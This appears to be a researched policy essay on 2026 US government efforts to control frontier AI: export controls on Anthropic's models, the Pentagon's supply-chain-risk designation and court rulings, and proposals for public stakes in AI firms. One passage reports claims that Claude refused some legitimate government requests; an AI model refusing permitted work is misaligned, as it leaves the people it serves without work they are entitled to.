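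The order was also poorly suited to the danger. If a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, an American criminal could misuse it as easily as a foreign one. The worldwide shutdown went further than the ban on foreigners ordered in the letter, and would have protected the hospital better. A nationality rule makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign intelligence services. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* mentions a Financial Times report that the NSA was already using Mythos for cyberattacks, so officials may have had good reason to think other governments would want to do the same.

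### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS regularly sends these letters to chip companies about customers in China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says the method was familiar but the breadth of this letter was unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

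The letter cited two legal powers. The first is a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is hard to apply to a French hospital or a Canadian student. The second is a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows temporary controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". Congress wrote that provision when AI was one of many technologies it might cover. Commerce had never before used it against an AI model already on the market, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

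Even if the models are a controlled technology, it is unclear whether letting someone use them is an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company *releases* the technology. An Anthropic engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but an ordinary user gets only answers to questions and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling ordinary use a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

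Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through *distillation*, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules on foreigners inside the United States still do not cover the finished program. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers might instead count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such items.

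Rozenshtein concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made resolving the legal question much less urgent. If Commerce uses the same power again, the next company will face the same uncertainty and will probably obey first, as Anthropic did.

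### What the government obtained

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted partners" in the United States, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports these terms from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters saw. The agreement covered future models as well as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* says Anthropic also offered the government more early access. Anthropic trained new filters against the techniques in Amazon's report, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested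 the filters. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic said the filters would stop those techniques 99.9% of the time but would also interrupt more harmless programming work. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, adds that an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer some of the blocked requests.

The government's power over exports therefore changed how Fable 5 behaved for Americans. Officials had no obvious legal power to order a change for domestic customers, but they could keep the model off the market until Anthropic made one. At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had received no public order of this kind, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked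 "the government picking the customers".

### Critics and supporters of the order

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. It had examined what it believed to be the basis for the order and found only minor flaws that other models on the market could also discover. If that were enough to withdraw a product, Anthropic said, no developer could release a new frontier model. The company had a great deal of money at stake, but HEAL Security reports that over 80 security specialists, including senior people at Nvidia and Adobe, made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick.

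Other critics focused on the procedure. Trump had signed an order for voluntary testing only ten days earlier. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the administration then "reached past" that order for a faster, less accountable power. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that officials had reviewed the model before its launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint. Some observers suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce could have weakened that suspicion by publishing its evidence or applying the same test to other developers' models.

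Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, defended the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). She wrote that if officials think foreigners may be about to obtain a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. This is reasonable for the first few days, when the government could not be sure how serious the problem was, but it is less convincing as a defence of never giving the company written reasons. The law professor Théodore Christakis took a position between the two sides in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). He thought the government's concern might well be legitimate and warned Europeans against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them.

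### The reach and steadiness of export powers

Export powers work best where the United States controls something that others cannot easily replace. They cover chips made in Taiwan, servers assembled in other countries and, since November 2026, data centres that rent out chips they bought years ago. They take effect even faster on a closed model, because its developer can switch it off in an evening, whereas a chip already in China keeps working. But they do little to restrict published weights, and they cannot recall a Chinese model. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that while Fable 5 was off the market, investors complained that Washington was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Using these powers against American models can therefore weaken the lead that chip controls are meant to protect.

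The restrictions on China's access to the best chips have lasted for four years and survived a change of president. Biden's requirement that American companies report on their frontier models did not survive, so binding rules have lasted much longer against a foreign rival than against American companies. Officials have still changed course repeatedly on the details. The Trump administration blocked the H20 chip, then allowed it within three months. It later allowed a far more powerful chip, then restricted rentals of that chip in Malaysia. The June order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

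Licensing makes these reversals easy. Once a product needs a licence, officials can refuse every application or approve hundreds of thousands of chips without a new law from Congress, and they can attach conditions that have little to do with security. The forecasters were right that governments would restrict access to advanced AI. They mostly expected the restrictions to follow from the technology's growing importance, but Washington loosened its controls on chips and models even though neither had become less important in the preceding weeks.

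## Whether governments can make developers serve military needs

Officials can use a licensing rule to keep a model away from people, but getting a company to supply a model to the armed forces on the government's terms is harder because the company has to cooperate. The prediction that governments would seek control covers command as well as ownership, and the clearest test of command is what happens when a developer refuses a military demand. In the United States, two leading developers have publicly refused such demands, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.

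### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme for sorting drone footage, in April 2017, and Google joined under a subcontract reportedly worth about $9 million at first. After staff protested, Google told employees on 1 June 2018 that it would leave the project when its contract ended the following March. A week later it published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

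General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American military officer, publicly criticised Google, but the Pentagon did not punish the company. It had little need to, because other firms wanted the work, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over much of it. Google reversed its position over the next seven years without the government compelling it. The company dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its own staff.

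### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. It wanted prototypes for combat and office work, and was especially interested in agents that could carry out multi-step tasks. The Pentagon could spend far less than the ceiling, and committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start.

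American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, which reproduces an early court decision in the dispute. The fullest public account of what followed is in a later decision by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin writes that the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. From March 2025 the company also supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users.

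Anthropic allowed these users some things it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not enforce its policy by technical means.

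### The dispute over terms

By Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Department of Defense insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except one on surveillance and one on weapons.

In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. On 9 January Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order for all Pentagon AI contracts. Michael was also troubled by an Anthropic executive's comment to another supplier, which questioned the use of Claude in a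 military operation. Judge Lin found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that using the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply chain designation implied it was a danger.

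Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

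A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If Hegseth had been able to enforce the ban as he wrote it, Anthropic could have lost the data centres where it trains its models.

The formal measures were narrower. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which let him keep its products out of certain Pentagon systems and contracts. He relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The company received the notices on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

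Civilian agencies also obeyed Trump's order. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told Anthropic to stop work. On 9 March the company sued in California and in Washington, D.C.

### The arguments for each side

The department's best argument is that military decisions should be made by people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander who depends on ten suppliers also should not have to learn ten private codes of conduct, each stricter than the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and a requirement to call the company for an exception would have come close to that.

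The department also had a practical worry, because developers train models to refuse some requests and a customer cannot be sure beforehand which ones. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary sympathetic to the department, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, even if nobody at Anthropic had intended it. Developers also replace their models often, so a customer has to keep trusting the company long after signing the contract.

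Anthropic accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but it claimed a right to choose what it sells. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets without supervision, something a manufacturer is well placed to know. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out their use.

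Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Officials could never have read all those records, but a model could combine them into a file on almost everyone. The executive branch would also decide for itself, often in secret, what counted as lawful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

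Both sides can largely be right, since a government may decline to buy a model that comes with limits and a company may decline to sell one without them. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendor, and her first order in March did not require it to keep using Claude. The lawsuits were about what the government could do, beyond choosing another vendor, to a company that had refused its terms.

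### Two laws and two judgments

Anthropic won an early ruling in the California case on 26 March, when Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the other designation, refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran, and thought Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

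The final judgments also differed, mainly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
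|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Section 4713 of the general procurement code |
| Judgment | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated the Constitution | Harmless, since a hearing would not have changed the decision |
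| Effect | Blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the first designation | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Judge Lin had a strong factual basis for concluding that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The government had backed away from Michael's claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model, since Claude does not change after the military installs it. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, which Michael had based partly on the company's statements to the press.

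In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the second law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

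Her objection seems right about the consequences, however the statute should be read. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the department could exclude any of these developers after a failed negotiation, using a law that Congress aimed mainly at hostile foreign suppliers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive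 in three major cases since 2018.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, while civilian agencies and companies are free to use it. In September the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company also forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That would be a much broader refusal than the one in the court record, where Anthropic refused only two uses.

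### Competitors and their employees

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. In a message to staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

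In July, OpenAI also published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

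If these limits go beyond the law, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which would support Judge Lin's view that officials were mainly angry about public criticism. If the limits only repeat what the law already forbids, the department gave up nothing, and Hegseth got the terms he wanted from Anthropic's competitor. Which is true depends on the exact wording of the contracts and on who decides whether a particular use breaks them.

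Some employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. Thirty-eight AI workers at major companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington in a personal capacity. In 2018, Google's staff had demanded that their own employer leave a military project, and Google did. The 2026 briefs instead defended a competitor's right to refuse, and OpenAI and Google went on working with the Pentagon.

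Trade associations for government contractors were also worried, telling the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or a hearing. This fear may be the most effective part of the punishment, since a company that has watched Anthropic's experience may quietly accept the next demand. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened, but OpenAI's published limits suggest that developers have not given up on setting terms.

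### Punishing a supplier and compelling one

The government made Anthropic's refusal expensive, but Anthropic kept both limits and the department turned to other suppliers. The 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about remaining customers.

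Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. By then Judge Lin had been blocking the harshest measures for almost eight months, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic could have kept refusing if Amazon and Google had been forced to choose between it and the Pentagon. Hegseth's wider ban came closest to making refusal impossible, but it failed because he had no legal authority to impose it.

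Competition among suppliers explains much of the outcome. Because the armed forces could replace Claude within months, Anthropic's refusal did them less damage, and officials had an easier option than compulsion. Competition would also have weakened an order under the Defense Production Act, because Hegseth himself had said he had many other vendors. The department never issued such an order, so no court has decided whether the government can make a developer retrain a model or hand one over without its usual limits.

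Replacing Anthropic caused some difficulty, which suggests that the outcome might be different with fewer suppliers. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The government also wanted Anthropic's Mythos models for cybersecurity. By April the NSA was using one, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened a newer version to approved government security teams. Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment", which let the administration keep treating the company as a risk in one setting and a partner in another.

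Anthropic was willing to supply Mythos, so that episode did not test whether the government could force a developer to cooperate either. A Cairo Review article predicts that once models become central to military operations, the government will demand guaranteed access and the power to override a developer. If a company refused to provide the only adequate model for an urgent military task, officials would have a much stronger legal argument that the model was essential.

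The dispute gives some support to the claim that governments would seek control of advanced AI. Hegseth demanded the power to set the terms of military use and threatened to take it by law. But his demand covered only the military's own use of Claude, not what Anthropic trained next or sold to the public, and most large defence customers would also like their suppliers to impose no conditions. The Commerce Department's order in June, which took two Anthropic models off the market, affected the public far more.

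## Whether governments have sought to own developers or build their own systems

Hegseth tried to dictate how the armed forces could use Claude, but he did not propose buying Anthropic or training a rival model at the Pentagon. Bostrom and Hogarth had thought governments might go that far. By December 2026 the US government had bought stakes in dozens of companies, including a maker of advanced chips, but it had not announced one in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer. As far as the public knows, it had not trained its own frontier model either.

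### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a race to AGI the first recommendation in its yearly report to Congress. The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every kind of thinking and outdo the sharpest minds at every task. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations with China, and the essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes it as well respected in Washington.

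The commission's plan resembles defence procurement more than the Manhattan Project. It asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The government would not have had to own a laboratory or employ the researchers. Its degree of control would have depended on the terms of the contracts, which the commission left open.

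One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The early forecasters had this motive in mind. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government and might have profited from such a programme.

Congress did not set up the programme. The commission can only advise, and Congress ignores much of what it suggests. Helberg joined the State Department in 2025, so the idea did not fail because it lacked a supporter in the administration. Congress's closest step was to tell the Pentagon, in the defence bill of December 2025, to form a committee on the future of AI, including AGI. Congress probably showed little interest because private investors were already paying for the race. But Aschenbrenner did not expect a government project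 until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

### The Genesis Mission and Stargate

A year after the commission's report, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Energy Department in charge. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the bomb programme. The order directs it to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories, train "scientific foundation models" on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research in subjects such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials.

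The order itself provided no money. Congress had provided $150 million that July for AI models based on the department's data, and in December the department announced more than $320 million for AI in science. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend $320 million about every four hours in 2026.

The Energy Department's planned computers are more impressive than the budget. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, planned a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, planned two others with the chip designer AMD, in a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. A machine like Solstice could probably train a capable general-purpose model if the department used it for that, since xAI opened its first large data centre in 2024 with 100,000 older and slower Nvidia chips.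 But the department wants these machines for science, and at Oak Ridge it agreed to share the computing power with the companies that helped to pay.

The Genesis Mission relies on the frontier developers for general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In January 2025 OpenAI had already agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the weapons laboratories to use. The government runs that model on its own machine, which makes it more independent than an ordinary customer, but it still depends on OpenAI for the next model. An intelligence agency might be training a larger model in secret, but it would need a very large data centre, which would be hard to hide.

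Stargate, the $500 billion plan for OpenAI's data centres, is private, though people sometimes mention it alongside government projects because Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, the day after he took office. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, and they said they would spend the money over four years. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help them build power plants quickly. The US government put in no money and received no shares, but Abu Dhabi had an investment through MGX, which its sovereign wealth fund backs.

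The same division of labour appears on the government's own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. In the 1940s the government owned the Oak Ridge plant and hired companies to run it, whereas under the new plan it would lease land to private developers.

### What the government owns

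The US government has gone much further in buying shares in companies than in building its own AI. Its largest holding is in Intel, which CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes as the only company headquartered in the United States that can produce advanced chips. Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. The Intel stake is a clear example of Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, which applies much better to chip factories than to AI developers because the leading developers are already American.

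In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Within weeks they had agreed that the government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Little of this was new money: according to Intel, $5.7 billion came from grants that officials had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a Pentagon programme for secure chips. The government paid $20.47 a share, less than the market price. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the holding was worth $42 billion by July 2026, although about a third of the shares were to stay in escrow until Intel met targets under the Pentagon programme.

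The government's shares give it very little power. It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. The new agreement also cancelled the government's rights, under an earlier $2.2 billion grant, to demand a share of Intel's profits or take money back. The government protected itself only on the future of Intel's factories. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. The shares are now worth several times that, so other shareholders would lose heavily, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep the factories.

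The golden share in U.S. Steel, by contrast, gives the administration control over some business decisions but no direct financial stake, as the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* points out. The deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, falls between the two. The Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's preferred stock and could end up with about 15% of the company, making it the largest shareholder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* adds that the Pentagon must also buy all the company's magnets for ten years above a fixed minimum price. The deal therefore binds the Pentagon as much as the company, because the Pentagon has promised not to take its business elsewhere.

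CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counted 30 such deals by July 2026, worth $26.7 billion, and the Cato Institute counted 41 companies by the start of December. Most of the deals are in minerals, energy, chips or quantum computing. Roytburg found that nine quantum agreements the Commerce Department announced in a single week were closer to outlines than to signed contracts. IBM, one of the quantum companies, also makes AI models, but not frontier ones.

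The US government does not keep a single list of what it owns. Four agencies hold the stakes, and only one, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority from Congress to own shares, under a law meant for investment in poorer countries. When Congress paid for the bank rescues of 2008, it also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Without a central record of its holdings, the government is poorly placed to direct forty companies. CSIS sees a different risk, that officials will favour the companies they own when they regulate a whole industry. The Commerce Department, for instance, owns part of Intel and also decides which of Nvidia's chips may go to China.

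In early December 2026 the news site Semafor reported that Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia. He had not yet raised it with the company, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and Nvidia had no unpaid grants that he could turn into shares. CBS News reports that a week earlier he had said on CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. He also owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which makes the idea even more awkward.

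The government had already influenced who ran Nvidia without owning any of it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that the board took him back eleven days later, after Trump had intervened personally and senior officials had assured it that his return was no threat to national security. The board may have wanted Huang back anyway, but it waited for the government's word on a decision in which the government had no vote. At Intel, by contrast, Trump publicly demanded that Tan go, and Tan is still there. Trump's influence over these companies seems to come much more from export licences, security clearances and public threats than from owning shares.

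### A public share in AI companies

In June 2026, discussion of public ownership extended to frontier AI developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), which cites the news site NOTUS. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and give every citizen a stake in their growth. The proposal did not specify who would contribute money or shares to the fund.

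Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far more demanding plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, the government would get voting rights and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns as direct payments. If the government seized half of a company, it would owe the owners compensation. A tax might avoid that, though the companies would surely sue, arguing that a tax this large amounts to a seizure.

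Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in the big AI companies, and called the idea "a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) describes how quickly the usual alliances broke down. Altman had discussed the subject with Sanders, a socialist who wanted half of Altman's company. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had warned that morning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and might end in Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) objects on similar grounds.

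Trump wanted a much milder arrangement than Sanders did, in which the companies would hand over shares voluntarily. By July OpenAI was offering 5%, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Altman wanted every large American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $125 for each American, so a fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person about $6 a year from it.

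OpenAI could gain a lot from giving the government 5% of the company. The Decoder suggests that a close tie to the government shortly before OpenAI sold shares to the public would help protect it from regulation. A government that owned part of the company would also be tempted to rescue it with public money if it ran into trouble. In late 2025, OpenAI's finance chief mentioned government support but quickly withdrew the remark, and Altman said at the time that the government should not bail out AI companies.

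| Company or companies | Government's share | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel (2025) | No financial stake | Veto over major decisions |
| MP Materials (2025) | About 15% if the Pentagon converts its stock and uses its warrant | Largest shareholder |
| Intel (2025) | 9.9% | No board seat, and votes with the board on most matters |
| OpenAI (offer of July 2026) | 5% | Not settled |
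| Largest AI companies (Sanders's bill) | 50% | Voting rights and board seats |

By early December nothing had come of the talks. No other developer had publicly offered shares, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The new Congress may be less helpful to him. A Cato analyst told CBS News that Democrats would definitely look into the existing stakes when they took over in January 2027.

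Of everything in the table, only Sanders's bill would give the government control of a frontier developer. The government would hold half the votes, and because the other half would be spread among many investors, it could usually decide who runs the company and what it builds. Trump's version resembles the Intel deal. A 5% stake in OpenAI with no board seat would let the government share in the profits while Altman continued to decide what to train.

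### The motives for nationalisation

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner imagined a government taking over a developer because the developer's technology could decide who dominates the world. In 2026 a senator, a chief executive, a journalist and several academics argued for some kind of public ownership, but hardly any of them gave that reason.

Most of the June debate was about sharing AI's profits. Sanders argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should not go to a few billionaires. Altman and Trump also talked of giving citizens a share in the gains. China came up mainly from the opposing side, when Sacks said there was no point in beating China and then copying its methods. Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the Intel stake on national security grounds, but Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called it "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

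Others started from the opposite forecast and wanted the government to take over the companies if they failed. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders (no relation to the bill's sponsor) published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* in August 2026. They doubt that the two companies can make a lasting profit, because models are very expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away similar ones. Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Investors and executives would get no golden parachute, and staff would earn civil service pay.

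That last condition may be the plan's biggest weakness, because the researchers are most of what the government would be buying. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave for any private laboratories that still paid more. Few such laboratories might remain if the whole industry had collapsed, but if only one or two companies had failed, the government would take over their data centres and lose their best researchers to competitors such as Google.

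Schneier and Sanders also care about who controls AI, and hope that public models would follow "democratic values rather than corporate profits". Control is the main concern of the journalist Spencer Ackerman. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to seize it without paying them. Of the 2026 proposals, his comes closest to the early writers' reasoning, because he treats AI as a weapon. But he fears its American owners, and he also complains that AI is becoming embedded in the national security state, which Aschenbrenner expected to run the project. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, but neither that law nor the Constitution allows a seizure without payment.

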